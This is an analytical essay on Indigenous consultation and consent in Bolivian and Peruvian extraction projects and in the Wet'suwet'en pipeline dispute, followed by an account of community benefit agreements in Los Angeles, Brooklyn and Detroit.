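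On June 25 a government commission traveled to one of the communities, Yerobiarenda, to negotiate compensation. The Yaku Igua leaders refused to discuss money before a consultation. They blockaded the plant the same day, and Guaraní leaders met and agreed to threaten to shut the valves on a major gas pipeline. Within days the hydrocarbons minister came, signed an agreement and promised social programs, a review of the license and a check on who owned several neighboring properties, but no consultation. Under a second agreement, in May 2013, state agencies would pay for development projects that the Yaku Igua proposed. The plant began test operations in October 2014, and in 2019 it exported gas worth more than $44 million.

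*From the implementation gap to Indigenous empowerment* (Wright and Tomaselli, 2019) traces many of the flaws in Bolivian consultations to the projects' environmental impact studies, which miss some impacts and reflect the government's preference for extraction.

### Approval in every case

Zaremberg and Torres Wong (2018), in *Participation on the Edge*, compared mining, oil and gas projects in Bolivia, Peru and Mexico, some with a consultation and some without. They looked at whether the community kept extraction off its land, whether it got a share of the money, and whether the state used less repression. In many cases, the community did not get all three outcomes.

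The wider research behind this comparison covered dozens of mining and oil projects, and Torres Wong reports that every consultation ended in approval. Mexico had held only two consultations by 2016. That year, Bolivia's electoral authority said it had accompanied 165 mining consultations in 12 months, according to a report listed in Torres Wong's *The Indigenous Right to Self-Determination in Extractivist Economies* (2023).

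Torres Wong gives several reasons for the approvals. The agencies that run consultations are often the ones promoting the projects. Many communities live on poor land without basic services, so they come to bargain for jobs, roads and clinics. They also have the impression that they cannot reject a project, which is legally true in Peru.

The 2015 consultation on Block 192, an oil concession in the Peruvian Amazon, illustrates what communities can still negotiate when they cannot refuse a project. Companies had been drilling in the area since 1971, and in 2013 and 2014 the environment ministry declared emergencies in four river basins after finding excessive lead, arsenic and oil in water and soil. The consultation opened on May 14 and closed on August 26, within the 120-day limit. According to a newspaper report cited by Alva-Arévalo, Indigenous representatives said that toward the end the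 energy minister gave them at most two hours to accept the government's offer on a social fund, because the contract was about to close. If this account is accurate, the drilling was already settled and only the terms of the fund remained open.

In *Consúltame de verdad* (2018), the Peruvian organization CooperAcción found that communities were not told enough about a project's impacts during the information stage of mining consultations. They therefore had to bargain over compensation without knowing how much damage it was supposed to cover.

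### Whether protest does better

There is good evidence for the blunt conclusion that protest stops projects and consultation only settles their terms. In Tambogrande, in northern Peru, residents held their own referendum on a Canadian company's mine in 2002. Turnout was 78 percent and 98 percent of voters opposed the mine, so about three-quarters of the electorate voted against it. The government did not accept the result, but the opposition persuaded the company to leave. In 2007 about 90 percent of voters rejected the Río Blanco mine, also in the north. The government again refused to recognize the vote, but the mine suspended operations, at least for a time, after Congress intervened.

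Torres Wong's cases support the same conclusion, and one chapter of the book is titled "Rights do not matter, political power does." In Morel's account, the only places that kept extraction out were Chetilla in Peru, Challapata in Bolivia and Capulálpam de Méndez in Mexico. None had gone through a state consultation. All three had strong local organizations that made decisions collectively, and had shown that they could manage their own resources for residents' benefit.

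Still, these comparisons can't show that consultation causes approval, because governments choose where to consult. Morel reports that they tend to consult where they know they have a chance of negotiating. Suppose a ministry is considering ten projects. Residents at seven sites want jobs and royalties, while those at the other three would rather keep farming. If the ministry consults the seven and finds reasons to skip the three, all seven consultations will end in agreement, and any project that protest stops will be one of the three. The results would look just like Torres Wong's even if consultation had changed nobody's mind.

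Protest also sometimes fails, or wins only money. The Gran Chaco blockade brought a minister to negotiate within days, but the Guaraní got social programs and the plant stayed in place. Protest can be very dangerous, too. At Bagua, 33 people died less than two weeks before Congress revoked two of García's decrees on June 18, 2009.

The right to consultation can also matter in court. In 2004, the Awajún and Wampis peoples of northern Peru agreed with the state on the boundaries of a national park in the Condor mountains. The owner of the gold-mining company Afrodita lobbied ministers, and in 2007 the government created a park 58 percent smaller than agreed, which left the mine site outside it. The energy ministry approved exploration in December 2009 without consulting either people. It suspended the work two months later, after 52 communities threatened to protest.

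The owner then split the concessions among several companies so that they qualified as small-scale mining, which had looser rules. A state property agency classed 56 hectares of the site as abandoned land and granted access to it. The regional government authorized extraction in April 2016 but withdrew permission that December. By then the company had built camps and exploration had damaged the area. In 2019 a court in Lima annulled 111 mining concessions on Awajún and Wampis territory because nobody had consulted the two peoples. It held that a community may have a right to consultation even if it lives outside a concession, so long as it is nearby or the project could harm its environment.

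An agency can approve a mine even if the people it consults refuse, but a court may cancel the concession if the agency never consults them. A community that wants to stop a mine may therefore do better by staying out of the consultation, and Wright and Tomaselli report that refusing to take part has become a successful way to stop projects in Peru. The country's Constitutional Court has tried to prevent this by describing consultation as an obligation for Indigenous peoples as well as a right.

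Protest and the right to consultation often work together. Communities with strong organizations can stop a project, and a missing consultation gives them a legal argument as well as a grievance. When communities do take part in a consultation about a mine or oil well, it normally settles what they receive but doesn't stop the project.

### Who has gained

A higher price is still a gain for people with little money and few public services. Morel lists three sets of beneficiaries from Torres Wong's research: the Achuar and Quechua of Andoas, the district where Block 192 lies; the Guaraní of the Bolivian Chaco; and the Yaqui of Sonora in Mexico. All had enough local influence to bargain, and those who favored extraction secured good terms. The Mosetén in Bolivia and the Kukama Kukamiria and Capanahua in Peru were too weak politically to negotiate with the state on equal terms. Consultation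 did not make up for that weakness, and it often created new divisions between community members who supported the result and those who questioned it.

Torres Wong's later study of six communities in the same three countries reached the related conclusion that communities gained more control over their own affairs when they could combine favorable laws with economic resources they already had. This suggests that the communities most in need of protection may benefit least from a right to be consulted.

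Consultation has brought recognition to more communities than it has brought money. Peru's first completed consultation under the 2011 law was about a conservation area on the ancestral land of the Maijuna and Kichwa, and the founder of a Maijuna federation told Sanborn and Paredes, "We have been the protagonists." Even a bad process can help Indigenous peoples. Wright and Tomaselli describe some who used public forums, the press and the courts to show that the state had violated their right to consultation, and so won support and a place in negotiations. They cite few outright successes, but one concerned a proposed oil and gas project at Tres Islas in Peru, where officials treated consent as the goal.

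The evidence on repression is harder to interpret. Zaremberg and Torres Wong point out that governments and companies value consultation because it can reduce violence and let projects advance under steadier political conditions. Communities that accept a project may be safer as a result. But Wright and Tomaselli found that states sometimes repress Indigenous leaders who protest against irregularities in the consultation itself, so communities that object have less reason to feel safe.

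Demand for minerals and land for clean energy is adding to the pressure on Indigenous territories. Indigenous Peoples Rights International (2026) reports that faster extraction is already doing irreversible damage to Indigenous lands and cultures in Latin America. At the UN climate conference COP30 in 2025, governments adopted a decision recognizing the importance of Indigenous rights, including prior and informed consent. Peru's statute sets a lower standard than consent, and a compendium from the Ministerio de Cultura (2025) reprints the statute's statement of purpose unchanged.

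## The Wet'suwet'en and the Coastal GasLink pipeline: who speaks for a people

The disputes in Peru and Bolivia were mostly about whether the state had to accept a people's answer. The Wet'suwet'en of northern British Columbia gave two conflicting answers to a proposed gas pipeline across their territory. Five elected band councils signed agreements for it, while most of the hereditary chiefs refused it. Coastal GasLink, a subsidiary of the Canadian company TC Energy, built the pipeline anyway. It runs about 670 kilometers from near Dawson Creek, in the northeast of the province, to an export terminal at Kitimat on the coast.

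### Bands and houses

Band councils exist under the Indian Act, a federal law from 1876. Members of a band elect a chief and councillors, who run local services and manage the reserve, a small area that the federal government holds for the band.

The houses are much older. They are kinship groups traced through the mother's line, and each has its own territory. The Supreme Court of British Columbia's *Coastal GasLink Pipeline Ltd. v. Huson* (2019) counts 13 houses in five clans, each house with a head chief and the power to make its own decisions. A chief holds a name passed down within the house and has a duty to protect its land. The Office of the Wet'suwet'en represents 12 of the houses in talks with companies and governments. The other, Dark House, has acted separately since 2010.

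The same person can belong to both systems. Freda Huson, the spokesperson for Dark House and the first defendant in the company's lawsuit, was also an elected member of the Witset band council, which signed an agreement with the company.

### What *Delgamuukw* decided

Hereditary chiefs had already gone to court over this land. In *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia*, Wet'suwet'en and neighboring Gitxsan chiefs claimed separate portions of 58,000 square kilometers, according to *Delgamuukw v British Columbia 1997*, a summary by Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada. The trial included 318 days of evidence.

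In 1997 the Supreme Court of Canada held that Aboriginal title is a right to the land itself, not only a right to hunt, fish and gather there. The Court also confirmed that title in British Columbia had never ended, according to the BC Treaty Commission. Title holders have exclusive possession of the land and of its timber, minerals, oil and gas. But the Court did not decide whether the Gitxsan and Wet'suwet'en held title. It ordered a new trial, which never took place, according to the Centre for First Nations Governance's *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia*.

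The Court ordered the new trial partly because the chiefs had changed their case on appeal. They had first sued house by house, then merged their claims into one for each nation, which the Court thought was unfair to the province. It therefore never ruled on whether title belonged to a house or to the whole nation, a question that bears directly on the pipeline. It also left self-government undecided. Governments could still infringe title for strong enough reasons, and the consultation they owed would range from discussion to, in some cases, full consent.

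### How benefit agreements work

In 2012 British Columbia's Environmental Assessment Office gave Coastal GasLink a list of groups to consult, including the Office of the Wet'suwet'en, Dark House and the five bands. The company paid the bands to take part, and four submitted studies of how the pipeline might affect their economy and use of the land.

Talks like these usually lead to an impact and benefit agreement, the rural counterpart of the contracts city developers sign with neighborhood groups. The company promises money, jobs, training and contracts for local firms. In return, the First Nation typically promises to support the project, or at least not to oppose its permits or sue over them. It may also have to discourage its members from obstructing the work.

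Coastal GasLink signed agreements with all 20 elected councils along its route. It forecast that they would receive more than C$338 million over the life of the pipeline, an average of about C$17 million each. Many of the benefits depended on construction starting and finishing. Once a council had signed, its members stood to lose money if the hereditary chiefs stopped the project.

The company's agreements are often confidential, so members may be unable to check what their council has promised or whether neighboring communities got a better deal. That makes it hard to call their consent informed. The province's own pipeline agreements are more open, and a list from the Government of British Columbia (2017) includes public agreements with all five Wet'suwet'en bands.

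The Yellowhead Institute, an Indigenous-led research center, examined an unsigned agreement between Coastal GasLink and a First Nation. In it, the company promises not to convert the pipeline to carry crude oil or bitumen without the First Nation's consent. A council can therefore gain a veto by contract, but only over the changes the contract lists.

Officials can also treat an agreement as consent to the whole project. They have to show that they consulted properly, and a signature is convenient evidence. The Government of British Columbia cited the company's agreements with "all 20" elected councils in its account of the dispute. This figure depended on which councils were considered to be on the route. The Narwhal, a Canadian news outlet, lists six elected Wet'suwet'en councils, one of which, Hagwilget, did not sign. More importantly, the figure left out the houses, and a council's signature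 shows only that it preferred the deal to no deal. If a council expected the pipeline to go ahead regardless, it was bargaining over compensation, much like the communities consulted about Block 192 in Peru.

### From the first gate to the finished pipeline

Around 2012, Huson and others built two gates across a bridge over the Morice River, with a sign that read "NO ACCESS WITHOUT CONSENT." They put visitors through what they called a free, prior and informed consent protocol. They turned away pipeline crews and police but let in contractors for a logging company.

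The Office of the Wet'suwet'en declared its opposition to the pipeline in 2014 on behalf of its 12 houses. It had taken part in the environmental review and proposed another route, by McDonnell Lake. The company rejected that route because of its cost, the width of the pipe, its closeness to towns and, the company said, greater environmental damage. The Office turned down offers to negotiate a benefit agreement, and Dark House refused even to meet.

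The dispute escalated after the owners of the export terminal decided in October 2018 to build it. In December, Justice Church of the provincial Supreme Court ordered the people at the bridge to let the company through. Another group then blocked the road at kilometer 44. On January 7, 2019, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) climbed over that barricade and arrested 14 people. The contempt proceedings against them did not go ahead, and in April the company and the camp at the bridge agreed on terms of access.

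On December 31, 2019, Church granted a longer injunction. Huson and her co-defendant argued that the company also needed permission under Wet'suwet'en law. Church accepted that this law existed, but held that Canadian courts could not enforce it until a treaty, a statute or a court ruling recognized it. She also found the Wet'suwet'en "deeply divided" over the pipeline and left the larger constitutional questions for a trial. In *Court Finds Indigenous Law Not a Defence to an Injunction*, the law firm Bennett Jones read the judgment as confirming the authority of band councils to speak for First Nations. But Church noted that the reach of each system of Wet'suwet'en governance was in dispute, and she did not resolve that dispute.

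In January 2020, hereditary chiefs told the company to leave, and the RCMP moved in again the next month. Supporters elsewhere in Canada responded with blockades that disrupted passenger and freight trains for several weeks, according to ENR's *Draft Deal Restarts Work on Disputed $5B British Columbia Gas Pipeline*.

On February 29 the chiefs and the two governments agreed on a draft memorandum, which they signed in May. Both governments accepted in the *Memorandum of Understanding Between Canada, British Columbia and Wet'suwet'en* (Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada, 2020) that the houses hold title to the territory under the nation's own form of government. The parties gave themselves 12 months to negotiate some of the details. Ricochet reported that band councils protested against the deal. Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Wet’suwet’en MOU sets precedent for hereditary authority* described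 it as placing the hereditary chiefs' authority over the territory above that of the elected councils.

Plant's *Chiefs, governments to sign rights understanding after BC pipeline protests* noted that the memorandum did not address the pipeline. The governments had named the houses as title holders, yet they left in place permits that the chiefs of those houses had opposed for six years. In September 2021 the parties brought in Miles Richardson, a Haida leader, to help them talk. Two months later, police enforcing the injunction arrested more than 30 people, including journalists. The company finished the pipeline in 2023.

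Court cases over the arrests continued into 2025. In 2024 a judge convicted the hereditary chief Dsta'hyl of criminal contempt and did not accept Wet'suwet'en law as a defense. In 2025 the same court found that police had violated the rights of three people arrested in November 2021, partly by making racist remarks about them, but the three remained convicted of contempt.

In November 2026, all five Wet'suwet'en bands that had signed agreements became part owners of the pipeline, along with seven other First Nations. Gandhi (2026), in *12 First Nations Invest in TC Energy Coastal GasLink Pipeline*, reports that the group is buying 11 percent of TC Energy's 35 percent stake, or 3.85 percent of the pipeline. A federal agency is guaranteeing about $168 million in loans for the purchase. Another five First Nations had invested $65.3 million of their own money in October, according to Krugel (2026),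 in *Indigenous groups invest $65.3 million in Coastal GasLink pipeline in B.C*.

Tim Hodgson, the federal natural resources minister, told BNN Bloomberg that equity gives First Nations "real participation and upside" (*$168M loan guarantee provided for First Nations' investment in LNG pipeline*, 2026). Equity also gives their councils a stake in the pipeline's growth as TC Energy plans a $4.9 billion expansion that should double the pipeline's capacity. The hereditary chief Na'Moks responded that "this project destroyed our lands without our consent."

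### The case for each side

The hereditary chiefs claim authority over the pipeline route because it crosses house territories that the Wet'suwet'en never gave up by treaty. In their view, the powers of band councils end at the edge of the reserve. Hereditary chiefs brought the *Delgamuukw* case, and the 2020 memorandum supports their account of who holds title. They do not seem to have been holding out for money, since they refused to negotiate payments and offered a different route.

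The councils had strong arguments too. They said the Office of the Wet'suwet'en had avoided project agreements for fear of weakening its title claim, which left the councils to make sure Wet'suwet'en people benefited from the pipeline. Members elect their councils and can vote them out. Crystal Smith, the elected chief of the Haisla Nation in Kitimat, told the radio station CJME that First Nations governments had been "managing poverty" and needed income of their own to become independent.

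Some Wet'suwet'en members told the court what the work meant to them. Reginald Ogen ran the business arm of the Wet'suwet'en First Nation, a band of 255 people. A partnership involving the business had a contract worth about $75 million to run workers' camps and expected to employ 50 to 80 people. Ogen called the pipeline a "generational opportunity." Troy Young, a descendant of one of the chiefs named Na'moks, managed a company that was part-owned by a Witset partnership and had contracts to clear land and build roads.

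Members of the hereditary system also disagreed with each other. Theresa Tait-Day and Darlene Glaim, who both said they were hereditary chiefs, helped set up the Wet'suwet'en Matrilineal Coalition to negotiate over large projects. Its board had one member from each clan. "A few House Chiefs cannot make decisions for our nation," Tait-Day told the court. Huson's side disputed Glaim's right to a hereditary title and accused the company of using the coalition to get around the chiefs who opposed it. Coastal GasLink denied this.

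The accusation resembles what members of Sarayaku said about the rival community that CGC's consultants helped create there. Church could not tell whether groups like the coalition were the company's doing or part of a change in Wet'suwet'en government. Both could be true, because a company can encourage a faction that already has real grievances. An outsider who rejects every new body as controlled by a company would also prevent a people from reforming its institutions.

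A community could be hurt even when it agreed to a project. When the Witset band, then called Moricetown, joined a partnership for another gas pipeline, a statement published by the Government of British Columbia (2015) said that "many of our members have been hurt through this process." It also thanked hereditary chiefs who had supported the decision, so the split was not simply between chiefs and councils.

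### Which rule could have settled it

One option is to let the houses on the route decide. This fits the memorandum and Wet'suwet'en law as the chiefs describe it. But one of the houses has only about 140 members, and a single refusal could stop a project that 20 councils along 670 kilometers want. The rule also requires agreement on boundaries and titles. Glaim told the court that the camp at the bridge stood on Grizzly House territory and that Dark House had no claim to it.

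If band membership instead decided who spoke for the Wet'suwet'en, everyone would know who the representatives were. But members of one house can belong to different bands, and a band council could accept payment for a pipeline across the territory of a house to which few of the band's members belong.

Tait-Day's argument points toward a vote of the whole nation, but such a vote could approve the pipeline even if every house whose land it crossed had refused. Suppose the 13 houses were equal in size and the pipeline crossed the land of five. If everyone in those five voted no and everyone in the other eight voted yes, the pipeline would win with 62 percent of the vote. A vote arranged by officials could also displace the people's own way of deciding, as one did at Brooke's Point.

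The remaining option is to require both authorities to agree. The houses would be responsible for the land, and the councils for the jobs and services their members would gain or lose. Either authority could then block a project, and some projects that most Wet'suwet'en want would probably fail. This would still be the best of the four options for a permanent structure on house land, because if either signature were enough, a company could take its offer to whichever authority was keener and treat the other as an obstacle. The Wet'suwet'en would also need their own procedure for resolving disputes over titles, preferably before a company offered one side money.

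None of these rules was in force. Coastal GasLink had its provincial permits, so when the two authorities disagreed, construction went ahead.

### How far Canadian law goes

The basic protection is the constitutional duty to consult. In *Haida Nation v. British Columbia* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a government must consult when it knows of a claimed Aboriginal right and is considering a step that might harm it, even if the claim is unproven. The duty grows with the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the harm, but it does not include a veto. The stronger protection in *Tsilhqot'in* applies after a people has established its title. The Wet'suwet'en had not established theirs when the province approved the pipeline, because their case had never gone back to trial.

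British Columbia went further in 2019 with its Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act, which commits the province to aligning its laws with the UN Declaration. The Act also lets the government make a project depend on an Indigenous governing body's consent if the two sign an agreement. On July 15, 2026, the province signed such an agreement with the Simpcw First Nation for a copper mine, according to Bennett Jones' *BC Signs DRIPA Agreement Requiring Simpcw Consent for Yellowhead Copper Project* (2026). The mine's developer therefore knows in advance whose consent it needs.

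*Gitxaala v. British Columbia* clarified how much the Act requires without such an agreement. The Gitxaała and Ehattesaht First Nations challenged an online system that prospectors used to register mineral claims. In 2023 a trial judge found that the province had a duty to consult them, but that the Act gave them no remedy. In 2025 the province's Court of Appeal disagreed, by two to one, that the Act gave them no remedy. The majority held that the Act had brought the UN Declaration into the province's law "with immediate legal effect" (Mach, 2026, *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law*). Where provincial law conflicts with the Declaration, the province must work with Indigenous peoples to resolve the conflict.

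The ruling set off a political fight. Premier David Eby first promised to amend the Act, then proposed suspending it, and in April 2026 put off any change until the fall (Waters, *B.C.’s DRIPA drama, explained*, 2026). The Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the province's appeal. A new Conservative government now plans to repeal the Act in spring 2027. It has asked the Court to wait because repeal would make the case "moot" (FVN, *BC Attorney General Asks Supreme Court of Canada to Hold Off*, December 2, 2026). Attorney General Caroline Elliott said the Act had created economic uncertainty and that the province's constitutional duties would not change. But repeal would remove the legal basis for new agreements like Simpcw's.

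A federal Act from 2021 makes a similar commitment for the laws of Canada. In 2025 the Federal Court relied on it in a case brought by the Kebaowek First Nation and ordered more consultation over a nuclear waste site in Ontario, because the regulator had not taken the UN Declaration into account. The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the decision in October 2026. It held that the Act provides a framework for putting the Declaration into effect but does not by itself change what the regulator must do when it consults. Kebaowek has since turned to the Supreme Court of Canada, according to First Peoples Law (2026).

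The federal government has introduced Bill C-39, which would give officials one year from receiving a complete application to decide on a major project. Brown, a member of the Gitxaała Nation, argues in the commentary *Bill C-39, DRIPA, Gitxaała and the unfinished land question in BC* (2026) that faster approvals will not bring certainty while governments dismantle a framework for resolving questions of rights and authority. A year would be very little time for a people like the Wet'suwet'en, whose elected and hereditary leaders still disagreed about the pipeline long after construction began.

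## Community benefit agreements: Atlantic Yards, Detroit and AI data centers

People who live next to a planned arena or factory in an American city have no right to free, prior and informed consent, but they can vote, speak at hearings, lobby officials and sometimes sue. A community benefit agreement lets them trade some of that power for jobs, housing or money. Local groups sign a contract with the developer and promise to support the project, or at least not oppose it. These contracts are the urban counterpart of the impact and benefit agreements that band councils signed with Coastal GasLink.

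The developer usually needs something from the city as well, such as a zoning change, public land or a tax break. Officials find it easier to grant these when neighborhood groups testify in favor.

### The Staples Center agreement

Most later agreements copy one that a Los Angeles coalition signed in 2001. The Anschutz Entertainment Group (AEG) had opened the Staples Center arena downtown two years earlier and wanted to surround it with hotels, theaters, shops and apartments. Some of the city's poorest neighborhoods were next to the site. *The L.A. Live Community Benefits Agreement* (Saito and Truong, 2014) describes a coalition of 21 community organizations, five unions and more than 300 residents.

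The unions had reason to want a written contract. AEG had promised them living-wage jobs at the arena, but only verbally. Once AEG had its subsidies, it argued that the city's wage rule did not apply, and it kept its promise only after the unions renegotiated.

The coalition had leverage because it could delay the project. California law lets private groups sue over an inadequate environmental review, and a lawsuit could have held up construction for a long time. Marantz (2015), in *What Do Community Benefits Agreements Deliver?*, reports that the coalition's members waived certain legal claims, including some under that law, and promised to testify for the project at public hearings. The city council approved the project three months later.

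In return, AEG had to build or subsidize one affordable home for every five homes in the district and pay $1 million for parks and recreation. It also accepted targets that at least 70 percent of permanent jobs pay a living wage and that half of all openings go to groups such as low-income people living nearby. Missing these targets would not breach the contract, but AEG had to report on wages every year.

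The coalition's members could sue AEG without waiting for the city to act. The obligations also passed to any company that later bought or leased land in the district. The city then wrote the terms into its own contract with AEG, so officials could enforce them too.

In an agreement like this, residents sell their power to delay the project, so the developer will pay no more than the delay would cost. Suppose a lawsuit would cost the developer $5 million, while the project's traffic and rising rents would cost residents $20 million. The developer will pay up to $5 million to avoid the lawsuit, however much the residents stand to lose. If residents could refuse the project outright, they could hold out for the full $20 million or reject the project. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the residents have a property rule protecting their right to sue, but not one protecting their neighborhood.

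The coalition could not fully use even its limited advantage. The hotel workers' union expected the project to create many permanent union jobs, and its president was wary of anything that might delay it. Some coalition members wanted to redesign the whole district, but the coalition dropped that idea. AEG did not adopt most of the environmental measures the coalition proposed.

### What Los Angeles received

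The agreement required AEG to "develop or cause to be developed" the affordable homes, but didn't define "cause to be developed". In 2005 the city capped the developers' contribution at $40,000 per home, far less than a home cost to build. Coalition members asked for more, but the vague wording left them with little legal recourse.

Marantz found that 200 of the 377 affordable units that developers could count toward their obligations were in a YWCA dormitory for people aged 16 to 24 in a job-training program. The agreement had given priority to housing for families. The coalition's lawyer objected, but the coalition agreed not to press the objection in exchange for contributions to a community land trust linked to the coalition. AEG and the parent company of the developer behind the dormitory plan each gave $200,000.

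One immigrant familiar with the agreement told Saito and Truong that the developer "gave us pebbles." Marantz estimates that the developers put about $13.2 million into affordable housing, roughly a tenth of what the homes cost. City officials valued the project's public subsidies at $82 million in 2005.

The job program did better, after a bad start. About 200 of the coalition's candidates joined some 3,000 other people at the first hiring fair, and AEG hired very few of the coalition's candidates. AEG then set aside hours for them, and by the end of 2007 the coalition had placed 338 workers at the arena and a new theater. Joe Herrera, AEG's human resources director, said that only 3 percent of the coalition's candidates failed the background and drug checks, compared with almost 40 percent of other applicants. He thought the savings on recruitment alone made the program "completely worth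 it."

It is harder to say whether AEG met the overall job targets. AEG did not file a public wage report until 2014, when it said it had reached the 70 percent goal by 2013. Marantz searched for the required reports on local hiring but never found them.

Marantz also looked at an apartment building one block away whose developer had signed no such agreement. It had the same proportion of affordable homes and stricter income limits, because its public funding required them. But none of its apartments had three or four bedrooms, while some of the homes AEG helped fund did. The agreement may have produced more homes for large families without producing more affordable homes overall.

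### The eight groups that signed for Brooklyn

In 2003 the developer Bruce Ratner announced Atlantic Yards, a $2.5 billion plan for an arena and towers on 22 acres of Brooklyn. His company, Forest City Ratner, signed a community benefit agreement with eight groups on June 27, 2005. Brooklyn Paper reported that year that the company had invited the groups to the negotiations.

ACORN, a national organization that campaigned for low-income people, shaped the housing terms. BUILD, a local group, was to oversee job training and placement. The other signatories included a faith council, an association of minority contractors, a public housing group and an education consortium.

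Several of the signatories had a financial interest in the project. According to City Limits, a New York news site, BUILD got its startup money from Ratner. Members of BUILD and ACORN told Brooklyn Paper that they were already doing work that the developer might pay them for later if the project won approval. The education consortium received a $350,000 grant, and its director told Atlantic Yards Report (2006), a blog critical of the project, that the two sides had discussed this support before the signing. By June 2006 the known payments to signatories totaled $538,000, or about 0.02 percent of the project's announced cost.

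A consultant later evaluated the eight groups and, according to Atlantic Yards Report (2016), largely confirmed critics' claims that most of them had no track record in the community and had been set up to support the project. The blog adds that some of the people in the groups had done local work before. An attempt to find a grant writer to raise money from other donors failed, partly because people saw the groups as "fronts."

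Taking a developer's money does not prove that a group is a front, although this case looks like capture through funding. Neighborhood groups can rarely afford to run a training program for free. Atlantic Yards Report (2006) contrasts Brooklyn with the Los Angeles model, in which signatories agree not to accept a developer's money. The contrast is not that sharp, since AEG gave $82,000 to help set up the Los Angeles coalition's hiring program and contributed to the land trust. The more important difference is that AEG had to bargain with a coalition it had not picked.

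The Brooklyn signatories also spoke for people with a real interest in the project. Bertha Lewis, the director of ACORN, called the agreement a "labor of love" and told Saito and Truong that ACORN had studied the Los Angeles agreement as "the gold standard." The eight signatories mainly served low-income and working-class African Americans, who needed apartments and jobs. Many opponents were middle-class or affluent white residents who objected to the size of the towers, the traffic and the use of eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for a project. Critics accused the developer of using the agreement to set these two groups of people against each other.

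A tenant who needed a cheaper apartment and an owner about to lose a home could disagree about the deal and both be right about their own interests. The eight signatures showed that some organizations wanted it, but not whether the neighborhood as a whole did.

### What Brooklyn received

The plan promised 2,250 affordable homes. The agreement set a goal of giving minority workers 35 percent of construction jobs, or about 525 people a year for ten years. It also promised an independent monitor to report on jobs and contracts, but nobody ever hired one, according to Atlantic Yards Report (2016).

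Only the eight signatories could enforce the agreement. Mayor Michael Bloomberg had signed it as a witness, and the state agency overseeing the project said the agreement was outside its purview. Two of the signatories, ACORN and BUILD, shut down in 2010 and 2012, and City Limits later described most of the eight as defunct or dormant. At least one no longer existed by the time the Greenland Group bought 70 percent of the project. Atlantic Yards Report's *Did the Community Benefits Agreement survive the Greenland deal?* (2017) recounts that the agreement passed to the new joint venture.

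The arena opened in 2012. A Brooklyn newspaper later reprinted Douglas (2005), *Selling the Community Benefits Agreement to the Community*, with a note comparing the promises with the results so far. The note listed a high school for the construction trades, some free tickets, the use of a suite for less popular events, and an invitation to public housing residents to apply for possible jobs as cashiers and counter servers.

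Groups outside the agreement won firmer terms on housing. In 2014, local residents and the sponsors of BrooklynSpeaks, a coalition of community organizations, reached a settlement with the developer and the state. According to BrooklynSpeaks' *Community groups and local residents reach historic accord with New York State*, the settlement made the deadline for the 2,250 affordable homes ten years earlier and set penalties for missing it. The settlement also created a new oversight body and a fund to protect tenants.

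The project was still unfinished in 2026. The Irish Times' *New York unveils $5 billion plan to finish Brooklyn mega-development* (2026) calls it "a symbol of broken promises." That June the state agency proposed a $5 billion plan for more than 5,600 homes, more than 1,200 of them with income limits (Miller, *ESD pitches $5B plan to complete Pacific Park*, 2026). By September the new developers wanted more subsidies and permission for 2,382 more apartments, only 366 of them (about 15 percent) affordable, though they promised to build lower-income homes up front (City Limits, *In Atlantic Yards Reboot, New Developers Seek More Subsidies*, 2026).

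Even partners that still exist may decide not to enforce a promise. In 2022 the developers of two other projects, on Brooklyn's Atlantic Avenue, promised to make 35 percent of their apartments affordable. After interest rates rose sharply, the nonprofit groups that a city council member had recruited as partners agreed to renegotiate, according to City Limits' *How a 35% Affordable Housing Pledge in Brooklyn Was Torpedoed* (2026). The two buildings ended up with 25 percent.

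*Bait and switch?* (Engquist, 2026) defends the outcome. Higher interest rates had made the original deal unviable, and the developer donated a third lot for 46 affordable apartments, which brought the combined total back to 35 percent. This defense is reasonable, since affordable apartments help tenants only if they are built. But the partners renegotiated quietly after the developer had its new zoning, so residents had no chance to judge the new terms.

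### Detroit's ordinance

Detroit tried to solve some of these problems by requiring negotiations and putting the city in charge of enforcement. In November 2016, voters considered two versions of the law. One, proposed by a coalition of community groups, would have covered projects worth $15 million or more that received at least $300,000 in tax incentives. It would have required developers to sign a binding contract with a representative group of residents, businesses and nonprofits.

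The city council, supported by the mayor and business groups, offered a weaker version of the coalition's proposal. *Detroit's Community Benefits Ordinance* (Saha, Fraser and colleagues, 2024) reports that 53 percent of voters backed the council's proposal and 46 percent backed the coalition's.

According to the City of Detroit's *Detroit Community Benefits Ordinance* (2020), the winning version covers projects worth at least $75 million, but only if the developer also seeks a large public subsidy. This can be city land worth $1 million or more, sold below market price without open bidding, or more than $1 million in city tax breaks.

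For each project, the city's planning department draws an "impact area" and residents nominate candidates for a neighborhood advisory council. The City of Detroit's *Community Benefits Ordinance*, a guide for residents, explains how its nine seats are filled:

| Who chooses | Seats |
|---|---|
| Residents of the impact area | 2 |
| The planning department | 4 |
| City council members elected citywide | 2 |
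| The city council member for the district | 1 |

Officials therefore choose seven of the nine members, though only from the residents' nominees. The advisory council can act by majority, so these seven can outvote the two elected members on every decision.

The advisory council can question the developer, list its concerns and ask for specific benefits. The planning director must tell the city council how the city will address each concern, or why it will not. If the developer later breaks a promise, the advisory council can report it and ask the city council for a hearing, but only the city can enforce the binding agreement, which is between the city and the developer. The city council can also waive the process if it accepts that the requirements are impractical. Because the advisory council cannot stop the project or make the developer sign a contract with it, the process is consultation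 in the terms used for Indigenous peoples.

### What the evaluations found

Under the ordinance, the Detroit Pistons basketball team's practice center brought $2.5 million for 60 outdoor courts in city parks, and Ford's renovation of Michigan Central Station brought $10 million for affordable housing, job training and neighborhood improvements. The planner Lisa Berglund counted 168 benefits from the first ten negotiations, according to the American Planning Association's *Who Benefits From Detroit's Development Boom, and How?* At least a fifth of them duplicated existing policies, so residents spent some of their bargaining time on things they would have received anyway.

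Berglund also interviewed developers, who supported the process and said residents' ideas made their projects more useful to the neighborhood. Advisory councils did better when some members already belonged to community groups, and Torres Wong found much the same in Latin America.

Saha and colleagues interviewed seven people, including advisory council members and city officials. Members complained of too little time and information. One said a developer might have been talking to the city for three years before residents heard about a project, by which time "it's already a done deal." City officials replied that they choose members to balance each council by age of residence, geography and other characteristics, and that since 2021 members have received all essential documents when negotiations begin.

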